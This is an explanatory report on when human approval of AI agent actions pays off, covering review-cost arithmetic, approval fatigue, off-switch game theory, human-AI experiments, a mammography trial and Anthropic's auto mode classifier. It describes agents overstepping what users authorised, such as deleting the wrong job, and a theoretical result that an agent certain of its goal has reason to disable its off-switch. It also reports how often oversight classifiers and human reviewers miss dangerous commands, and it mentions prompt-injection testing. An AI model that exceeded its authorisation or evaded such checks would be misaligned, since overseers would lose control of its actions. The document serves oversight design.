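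Developers often use a cruder rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent ask whenever its confidence is low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a set budget. Nobody has to estimate a catch rate to use this rule, but it makes the agent ask before every email, because sending one is irreversible. If 1% of routine emails contain an error that costs $20, and reviewers catch 80% of those errors, reviewing each email prevents an average loss of 16 cents and costs at least $5.

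### How one prompt affects the next

The review rule treats each prompt as if it were the only one, so it ignores approval fatigue.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this with 125 possible actions by a coding agent, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. The simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action for the first 25 prompts, after which her reliability fell by two percentage points with each prompt, to a minimum of 20%. When she reviewed all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When she reviewed only the 64% that a risk score ranked highest, 42% got through, including those she never saw. Turan assumed the rate of fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation shows that asking less often can be safer, but not how often to ask a real reviewer.

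A company can add this effect to the cost of each prompt. Suppose the manager gets sixty prompts a day, each about a deletion with a 1% chance of causing a $10,000 loss. If one more prompt lowers her catch rate on the others by a tenth of a percentage point, the day's expected loss rises by $6, on top of the $5 of her time that the extra prompt takes.

Her time is also limited. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the time reviewers have. It cites research finding that when promotions left patent examiners fewer hours for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The manager already spends two hours a day on her prompts, so if the agent's work grew tenfold, she would need twenty hours.

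One response is to review only some actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an agent whose unreviewed mistakes can spread into its later work. If mistakes don't spread, the best policy is to review everything if the average harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of a review, and otherwise to review nothing. If they do spread, each additional unreviewed action adds more harm than the last. In one example, the harm from an isolated unreviewed action is a third of the cost of a review, and the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions.

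This model treats all actions as alike. A company that can tell which actions are risky would do better to review those than a random fifth, but some systems' errors may be harder to pick out than others'. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other 29.6%, so a company can't work out how much review it needs from the average error rate alone.

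### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) showed why it can be better to delay an irreversible decision that already looks profitable. Both papers are about natural areas and other irreplaceable assets, but the reasoning also applies to deleting records.

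Suppose deleting a set of old records now saves a company 30, but there is a 20% chance that the company will later need them, and not having them would then cost it 100. The expected value of deleting now is 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 10, so a manager who only compares deleting now with never deleting would delete them.

But she could wait until the company knows whether it needs the records. By then it will have paid for some extra storage, so deleting them would save only 27. There is an 80% chance that it won't need them, and if it does, it keeps them and loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 27 = 21.6, more than twice as much as deleting now.

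The OECD uses the term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information gained by such a delay. This value depends on uncertainty, an irreversible decision and a chance to learn more. If the company would learn nothing by waiting, deleting later would be worth 27 − 20 = 7, so it should delete now. If it could restore the records for 5 and so avoid the loss of 100, deleting now would be worth 29, and it would again have no reason to wait.

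*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how two quantities with similar names are related. Quasi-option value is what learning adds if the company waits, which is 21.6 − 7, or 14.6. The other kind of option value is the net advantage of waiting over acting now, which is 21.6 − 10, or 11.6. A manager choosing between waiting and acting now needs the second figure.

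*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for waiting before making an irreversible decision holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it can fail when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

An approval step delays an action, and the delay is useful only if somebody learns something during it. A company may learn more from a thirty-day window for restoring records than from a manager who clicks "allow" after two seconds.

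### Why an agent might let a person stop it

The review rule applies when a designer can make an agent ask a person. Other theoretical work considers whether an agent would have its own reason to let a person overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent whose only goal is to do what a person wants, but who is unsure what that is. The agent can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Switching off has a value of zero.

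Suppose the agent estimates that a deletion has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the manager and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Deleting immediately is worth 2 on average. If the agent instead proposes the deletion and she always decides correctly, it happens only when it is good, so deferring to her is worth 6 on average, a gain of 4. Her decision is useful to the agent because it contains information about what she wants.

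Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses what is best for her, the agent never does worse by deferring to her. It does strictly better whenever it is unsure whether the action would turn out good or bad, and gains nothing if it is already certain.

Human error reduces the gain from deferring. If the manager decides wrongly 30% of the time, deferring is worth 3 and the gain shrinks to 1. At 40% the gain disappears, and at 50% the agent would serve her better by acting without asking her. An agent that was 95% sure the deletion was good would gain by deferring only if she was wrong less than 5% of the time. With equal stakes on both sides, the person has to be right more often than the machine for deferring to help, which is the same condition Yu and colleagues found for their reviewers.

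The paper also gives a general formula for the gain from deferring, Δ, when the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C)

Here E[π′] measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value to her rises. Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the agent's best guess. The gain is larger when the agent is more uncertain and she is better at telling good actions from bad ones. It is smaller when the agent has strong evidence for one choice and she often picks the other. The paper's example is that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off-switch.

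Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. An agent with too little doubt is hard to correct, but one with too much becomes less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. A designer therefore can't solve the problem by making the agent as uncertain as possible.

The proof also assumes that the person's answer costs nothing. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds a cost for asking and another for checking. In one case it analyses, the agent asks only if it has seen a sign of danger, thinks the action is likely enough to conflict with what the person wants, and expects her to be worried enough to check. If she is complacent, the agent has no reason to ask.

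*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops another assumption, that the person knows everything the agent knows. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting files, which works on either the old or the new version of the user's operating system. Only the assistant knows which kind of code it has, and only the user knows which version she runs. The table gives the value of running the code in each case.

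| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| User has the old system | +3 | −5, because the computer crashes |
| User has the new system | −1, because nothing happens | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to allow the code only on the new system, which is worth 1 on average. The pair do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code, because a mistake with the old code does little harm. So it can be best for an assistant to act without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational.

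If the assistant could tell her which kind of code it had, however, she could allow only code that matched her system, and asking would be worth 2. The assistant has a reason to bypass her because she can't see which kind of code it has, so a more legible prompt would remove that reason. But Garber and colleagues show that giving the person only somewhat more information can sometimes make it optimal for the agent to defer to her less.

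These results support building agents that are uncertain about what people want, but they don't show that existing agents will accept correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent that treats its goal as certain has a reason to disable its off-switch unless the person is perfectly rational. Their game also has only one round, and the person is the agent's only source of information about her preferences. If the agent had another source, it might do better to disable the switch, learn what she wants and then decide.

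*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes work by Milli and colleagues, who found that an agent sometimes serves an imperfect person better by acting on what she seems to want than by obeying her. That helps her only if the agent has understood her correctly, and its confidence is poor evidence that it has.

### When removing the person is premature

The theory suggests a test with three conditions. Removing a person from a decision is premature if any of them holds:

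- The errors she would catch after all other checks are worth more than her review costs.
- Nobody has measured p, c or L.
- The removal would itself be hard to reverse, because the company would lose the skills and staff it needs to bring review back.

A reviewer's overall catch rate can overstate how much she adds to the other checks. Suppose an automatic reviewer already stops 75% of wrong deletions, and the manager catches 80% of them when tested alone. If the two make unrelated mistakes, she catches 80% of the errors that reach her, and her review prevents an average loss of $20 per deletion. But she might catch everything the automatic reviewer catches and only a fifth of what it misses. She would still catch 80% when tested alone, but her review would prevent an average loss of only $5 per deletion, which is less than it costs. The company therefore has to test her on errors that got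 past the other checks.

Measuring p takes more evidence than companies may expect. The financial documents paper gives a formula for how high the error rate could still be after a series of cases with no errors. For the customer-records agent's thirty clean runs, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 9.5%, far above the 1% in the worked example. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 2,995 clean cases. By the same formula, the company would need about 4,000 clean runs to show that errors were too rare to be worth reviewing for if there were no undo, and about 220 with the undo in the worked example.

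These figures assume independent cases. If one rule selects 12,400 accounts, those accounts are closer to one test of the rule than to 12,400. The cases also have to resemble the agent's future work. When Yu and colleagues applied their river model to ten other stations, it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days.

People also have to agree on what counts as wrong. Turan had a language model judge the same 125 actions in three roles. As a pragmatic reviewer it labelled 87 of them safe, and as a cautious one only 45. A company's managers could disagree in the same way, although these judgments came from a model.

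*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends measuring c by slipping known errors into the approval queue and counting how many the reviewer stops. If she caught 40 out of 50, her true catch rate would probably lie between 67% and 89%. That is precise enough for the deletions without an undo, where any catch rate above 6% justified asking. When reviewers can't check everything, a company also has to decide which tasks they should check. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) proposes an algorithm that learns, as results come in, which tasks most need human checking.

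Option value justifies requiring measurements before removing a reviewer but not before keeping her. If the company keeps her for another three months and tests her, it loses three months of her time, whereas if it dismisses her and then finds that it needed her, it could lose records it can't recover. This argument fails if the company never runs the tests, because an unmeasured reviewer may be useless or may do harm by blocking correct actions.

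A company can satisfy the condition about reversibility by making the removal of a reviewer easier to reverse. Otherwise, taken literally, the condition would protect every skilled reviewer forever. The company could switch off the prompts for one type of deletion while keeping the manager in her job, and switch them back on if errors reach a set rate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also suggests reserving a share of decisions for people so that they keep their skills, which would slow the decline Bainbridge described. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability, so that its autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default".

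### What the calculation leaves out

The review rule uses averages, which can hide correlated errors. Suppose the agent handles 3,000 active accounts a month and each has a 1% chance of wrongful deletion. If the errors are independent, the company loses about thirty accounts in a typical month. If they all come from the same faulty rule, it might lose none for years and then all 3,000 at once. The average is the same in both cases, but the company may not survive the second. A reviewer who accepts the faulty rule will also miss every error it causes, so the company can't infer much about this risk from a reviewer's record of catching 80% of unrelated errors.

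The rule also depends on whose losses the company counts. If a customer's warranty record disappears, she may bear most of the loss, and the company could easily leave that out of L. Review could then look unprofitable only because the company ignored harm to other people.

Accountability doesn't fit into the formula. *Flow-by-Flow* assumes that responsibility for errors stays with the human reviewers or the organisation using the system, so neither can blame the AI. The company may owe a customer an explanation from someone with the power to correct the mistake, even if reviewing each deletion would cost more than it saves. It could have a named manager answer complaints, with the authority to restore accounts or halt the agent, without making her approve every deletion.

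## Controlled experiments on whether a human check improves the decision

The worked examples of the review rule assumed a manager who catches 80% of wrong deletions. Researchers can measure the catch rate by giving people cases that the researchers already know the answers to. They can also compare the same decisions made with and without a human check. Most results are discouraging for human checks, but they depend heavily on who does the checking, what that person sees and how well the machine performs alone.

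### People and AI deciding together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together did a task. Many tested several set-ups, which gave 370 results to compare.

The experiments scored performance in different ways, such as accuracy, error or quality. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used a measure called Hedges' g. Leaving out a small correction for small samples, it is

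g = (average score of people with AI − average score of whichever did better alone) ÷ standard deviation.

Across the experiments, people working with the AI scored lower on average than the better of the two alone, with a g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). By convention this is a small effect. On a test with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) of ten points, it is a difference of 2.3 points.

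People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64). So the AI usually helped people, but not enough for them to match the better of the two working alone. The right comparison depends on the choices available. A hospital that can't legally let a machine diagnose patients should compare doctors who use AI with doctors who don't. A company that could let its agent delete records unattended should compare the agent plus the manager with the agent alone.

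The average combines two opposite patterns. When people alone beat the AI, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46), but when the AI alone beat people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same screen layout, participant pool and AI accuracy for different tasks. In the bird identification task, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. In the task of spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 55% of the time and the two together 69%. Participants must have overruled more of the AI's correct judgments of reviews than its incorrect ones.

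Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment over the machine's. They didn't test this explanation, but the pattern fits the river-temperature simulation, in which a reviewer had to be more accurate than the model on the cases she saw. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes the same problem in a newer medical trial. Doctors working through written cases scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

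The effect also depends on the kind of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, working with AI lowered performance, with an average g of −0.27. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release about the research, gives diagnosing medical cases and classifying deepfakes as examples. When people created something, such as text or an image, the average g was 0.19. That gain is uncertain, because only 34 of the 370 results came from creative tasks and the confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically reliable.

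Approving a deletion is a choice between two options, while working out what "inactive" should mean is closer to creating something. The findings therefore give some support to asking the manager about the rule instead of the deletion, though no experiment in the collection tested that choice. In more than 95% of the set-ups, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the work to people and others to the AI in advance. Their average g was 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so it is unclear whether dividing the work this way helps or hurts.

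These results don't show that approval steps are useless. Most of the measures count every mistake equally, although one wrong deletion can do a company more harm than many needless delays. Comparing the combination with the better of the person or the machine is also a demanding test, because a company can know which is better only after trying both. Results varied enormously between experiments, and all of them predate the agents that companies now use. If AI has since overtaken people at more tasks, adding a person would now make decisions worse in more cases, but experiments that ended in 2023 can't show whether this has happened.

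### Whether people could learn to do better

Most of the participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed how participants were trained in the 74 papers behind the pooled results (*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*). Typically, people came for one session, had no practice, judged about thirty cases and never found out which of their answers were right. Only ten of the papers included set-ups in which people learned the correct answer.

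In the set-ups with feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, with an estimated g of 0.12. Without feedback, the estimate was −0.17. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and Berger and colleagues call the evidence for a difference tentative.

The gap between results with and without feedback was larger where the AI explained its answers. With explanations and feedback, g was 0.3, but this rests on only 24 results and the interval includes zero. With explanations but no feedback, g was −0.31, a clear loss. A plausible reading is that explanations make people more willing to accept answers, and that people need to see some answers turn out wrong before they learn which explanations to believe.

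None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so the difference could be due to something else about the experiments that offered it. Berger and colleagues also looked at three studies that had published every individual answer. In these studies, participants followed a better-performing AI more closely over time, but only when they had useful clues about its reliability.

A manager who approves deletions gets almost no feedback of this kind. If she wrongly allows one, a customer may complain weeks later to a different department. If she wrongly blocks one, she may never hear about it. The company could send her a weekly list of the deletions she approved that someone later had to reverse. This would cost little, and the company could test whether the list helps reviewers catch more bad deletions by sending it to only half of them.

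### Removing one of two readers

The Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) is one of the most careful tests of removing a human check. Two radiologists normally read every scan in Swedish breast cancer screening. The trial tested whether AI could identify the scans that needed only one radiologist.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which a computer randomly assigned each woman, after her scan, to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of scans received each score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scans that scored 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious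 areas, but the radiologists looked at each scan without the marks first.

The researchers limited the risk in several ways. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read a scan alone. The researchers had also planned a safety check for when 80,000 women had joined, at which the AI-supported group had to have found more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women. It had found 6.1, against 5.1 with double reading, so the trial continued. However, the required minimum was low, since the AI-supported group could have found two fifths fewer cancers than the double-reading group and still met it.

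Nearly 106,000 women took part in the full trial. The table combines the cancer detection and workload results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The numbers of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

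| | AI-supported reading | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no significant rise in false alarms. The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which show what the readers missed. The researchers had agreed to accept the new method if they could rule out a rate more than 20% above that of double reading. The rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method narrowly met the agreed standard for being no worse than double reading. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is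 correct about the count, but a difference of eleven cases could easily be due to chance.

The trial doesn't show that removing a reader improves detection. The AI decided who read each scan and also pointed radiologists to suspicious areas, so the pointing alone may explain the extra cancers found. Some of those cancers may never have harmed the woman, since screening found 76 more cancers while interval cancers fell by only 11. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths or such overdiagnosis. All the scans were read at one hospital unit, with one company's software and one make of scanner. A radiologist still looked at every scan.

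Other designs have had mixed effects. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, describes the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI replaced one of two radiologists. The AI and remaining radiologist together found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists did, and so did the AI alone. The review advises against averaging such trials because they addressed different questions. Another review, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, found that replacing a reader with AI left cancer detection roughly unchanged, but the effect on the number of women called back ranged from a modest fall to a 90% rise. The large rises came from studies that recalled a woman whenever either the AI or the radiologist flagged her mammogram. Similarly, if a company lets either a manager or an automatic reviewer block a deletion, the pair will stop more wrong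 deletions but also more correct ones.

The records company could copy MASAI's method. A computer could randomly select half of the deletion batches to go ahead without the manager's approval, while the company keeps every deleted record until complaints have had time to arrive. The company would decide beforehand how many wrong deletions would end the experiment. Getting a result would take a long time because rare errors accumulate slowly. MASAI screened over 100,000 women and recorded 175 interval cancers, and many Swedish regions had already begun using AI support by the time the final results came out.

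A trial like this can't show what happens to the people who remain. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopies performed without AI, in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted AI and in 22.4% after they had used it routinely. The study had no random assignment, so other changes may explain the drop, but we would expect such a drop from Bainbridge's argument about fading skills.

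### How Claude Code's auto mode replaces approval prompts

Screening has well-trained reviewers and a long record of outcomes. Coding agents have neither, and their users often face a stream of approval prompts in the middle of other work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked before it ran a command or changed a file. In 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, which gives most of those decisions to an automatic reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the sequence:

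1. Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching text. The user's own rules also apply, except for those so broad that they would let the agent run any code it liked.
2. The agent can edit files inside the user's project without further checks, because version control keeps earlier versions and the user can inspect the changes.
3. A classifier, which is an AI model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, checks everything else, including system commands, web requests and files outside the project. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons through the case before deciding.
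4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the system returns to asking the user. If no user is present, it stops the agent.

The classifier must determine whether the user authorised an action, which is harder than recognising a dangerous command. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode should block that, because the job might belong to somebody else. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's commentary, so the commentary can't influence its decision.

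Anthropic later added hard denies, which are actions the classifier should never approve even if the user has asked for them, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own hard denies, so the records company could forbid its agent to delete any account with an open warranty claim.

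This arrangement sets the check for each action partly by how easily someone can undo the action. A change to a project file is easy to reverse, so nobody reviews it in advance. The user rejoins the decision only when the automatic reviewer and the agent keep disagreeing, and so sees a few unusual cases instead of every action.

### How often auto mode gets it wrong

In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates from three sets of actions. The first came from its employees' ordinary work, and the second contained actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Anthropic generated the third, a set of attempts to send private data out.

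| Actions tested | Number | Error counted | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreach by an agent | 52 | Harmful action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Generated data leaks | 1,000 | Harmful action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage nearly eliminates needless interruptions but lets more harmful actions through. That may suit ordinary coding, where a false alarm is a nuisance. In the earlier example, where each wrong deletion costs $10,000 and cannot be undone, the company would lose less by using the stricter first stage alone and accepting the extra blocks.

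The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday mistakes, and Anthropic calls it "the honest number". But it comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Those cases also include only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards. The sample excludes any harmful actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier might miss a larger share of those.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission. A manager could make the same mistake by assuming that a colleague's request to "clean up the accounts" covered erasing payment histories.

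Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and that switching to it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully. Anthropic's next study tested how carefully people read these prompts.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a workspace created for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no effect, because only the text on the screen had changed.

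The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The fall looks like approval fatigue, although people who got through fifty prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. But fatigue can't be the main problem, because even fresh testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands. Their catch rate started below the 20% minimum that Turan assumed for an exhausted reviewer, so limiting the number of prompts would have helped only a little.

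### What a person adds behind an automatic reviewer

A company might hope to combine the strengths of human and automatic review by having a person check whatever the automatic reviewer allows. Anthropic's figures make it possible to estimate the benefit. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers stopped 6 that auto mode allowed. Subtraction gives the other figures in the table.

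| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode missed 116 commands, and testers stopped 6 of them (about 5%). Together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116, so testers were more likely to miss a command that auto mode also missed.

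If each wrong deletion costs $10,000, a manager who performed like these testers and checked deletions after such a reviewer would save about 57 cents per deletion, far less than her review costs. If she were the only check and deletions couldn't be undone, she would be worth keeping, because catching even 13.6% of wrong deletions would save an average of about $14 per deletion.

A human reviewer might do better in practice, since an automatic reviewer could spare her most of the prompts and leave her less tired. But even if she caught 17% of the commands that auto mode missed, the combined catch rate would reach only about 91%. She might also do worse, because knowing that an automatic reviewer had already passed an action could make her trust the action more. The study tested neither possibility, since the testers and auto mode judged the commands separately.

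About one in ten of the commands, 110 in all, got past both. Another approval step of the same kind would probably not catch many of them. The company would need a different kind of protection, such as backups or an agent without permission to erase anything.

### How far to trust the vendor's figures

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let it run for longer, so it has an interest in showing that people are poor reviewers. Anthropic published the counts, so others can check the arithmetic. But it doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, and a company needs that figure as well as the catch rate to compare two reviewers.

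The artificial workspace is a more serious limitation. The testers didn't own the code and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do damage. A developer whose own database is at stake has more reason to read the prompt. But people who know that someone is evaluating them often take extra care. The study measured how paid strangers respond to coding prompts, so it is weak evidence about a manager who looks at one deletion a day, knows the customers and sees a readable summary of the affected accounts.

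The commands were also clearly dangerous, so they did little to test auto mode's judgment of what the user had permitted. Errors in that judgment caused most of its misses in the March test. Its 89% catch rate may therefore not hold for vague requests.

There is little independent evidence on auto mode. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation, used deliberately ambiguous requests and found that auto mode let through some actions beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic also paid outside firms to test auto mode. Working with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, it reduced the share of artificial attacks that auto mode missed from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried to mislead agents with instructions hidden in material they read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. But only 0.09%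 succeeded against the same models with all permission checks switched off, so nearly all of the protection came from the models themselves.

In the post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), a software developer who has long warned about hidden instructions, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

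Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later version made it the starting mode on every plan. A downloaded project can't turn auto mode on through its own settings, so the choice stays with the user or their organisation. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but the study gives little reason to expect that an ordinary approval prompt will make them review those changes well.

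### Letting users write the rules in advance

The experiments so far compared a person with a machine at the moment of decision, but a person could instead set the limits before the agent starts. In August 2026, Yan tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a study of 113 people who had no professional software background.

Each participant supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed eighteen actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI model let some actions through and sent the rest to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: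 spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

| Design | People | Unrequested actions blocked | Average number of prompts | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 142 of 238 (60%) | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 44 | 166 of 308 (54%) | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules written by the user | 35 | 97 of 245 (40%) | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

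People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who approved everything, a reliable difference. It was also about 14 points lower than the automated-review group's, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time.

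The rules failed mainly because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then usually said yes when the assistant asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a person's approval and 15 ran automatically. Some participants approved actions that they had said before the task the assistant should never take. This happened in 24 of the 56 cases where a participant was prompted about such an action.

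Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision to a moment when the action looks useful and the user is busy, even though it feels cautious. For private information, "never" would have blocked every unrequested action without stopping anything necessary, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Keeping their options open was reasonable, since they could not have known this in advance. They also reported feeling as much in control as the other groups did, so a company can't judge its oversight by asking reviewers whether they feel in control.

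In the automated-review group, the model sent all seven unrequested actions to the user, but people then approved 46% of them. If the system had blocked the actions it flagged instead, it would have stopped all seven, but also three of the eleven necessary actions. Claude Code's auto mode partly avoids this problem by telling the agent to find another way.

These participants stopped the assistant far more often than Anthropic's testers did. They saw at most eighteen prompts, in plain language, and more than a third of the proposed actions were unrequested, whereas the testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones. Any of these differences could explain the gap. The unrequested actions in Yan's study were also milder. Most people who were asked let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have been glad of the help, so approving an unrequested action was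 not necessarily a mistake.

The experiment has other weaknesses. It simulated a single day with no real money or data. It also had no formal ethics review because Yan had no access to a review board, though participants consented. Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment, but the result was similar without them. The study also used fixed tool categories that a researcher had checked. In a separate test where software categorized the tools automatically, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered.

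Yan suggests that a system could propose narrower rules after seeing a user's repeated choices, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient while still asking about new ones. For the customer records, a rule like "never delete an account that has paid in the last ninety days" would settle those cases before the agent begins, whereas "ask before deleting" would leave the manager reviewing every deletion again.

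Even a precise rule can fail if it applies to each action separately. An agent permitted to export a customer list and to send email could email the list to an outsider. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested an approval screen that shows what the pending action would complete when combined with earlier ones. With this screen, reviewers decided faster and made fewer unsafe approvals than with a log containing the same evidence, but the sample was too small to be sure of the drop in unsafe approvals.

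## What usage data and interviews show about how people supervise agents

The testers in Anthropic's experiment and the participants in Yan's had nothing of their own at stake. Usage records show what people do when an agent works on their own files, and interviews can suggest why. Nearly all of this evidence concerns programmers, and the largest datasets come from Anthropic.

### How supervision changes with experience

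Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of records. The first covers Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) made by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't link these calls into sessions.

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approval prompts about 20% of the time. Users with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

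Anthropic's explanation is that people move from being "in the loop", where they approve every step and have little reason to interrupt, to being "on the loop", where they have switched off the approval prompts and have to step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the published rates are averages over everyone with a given amount of experience, so they don't show that the people who switched off the prompts are the ones who interrupt. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

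More interruptions don't necessarily mean more protection from harm. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often stepped in to give the agent a correction or missing technical information (32%). Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five most common reasons was specifically to prevent a dangerous action.

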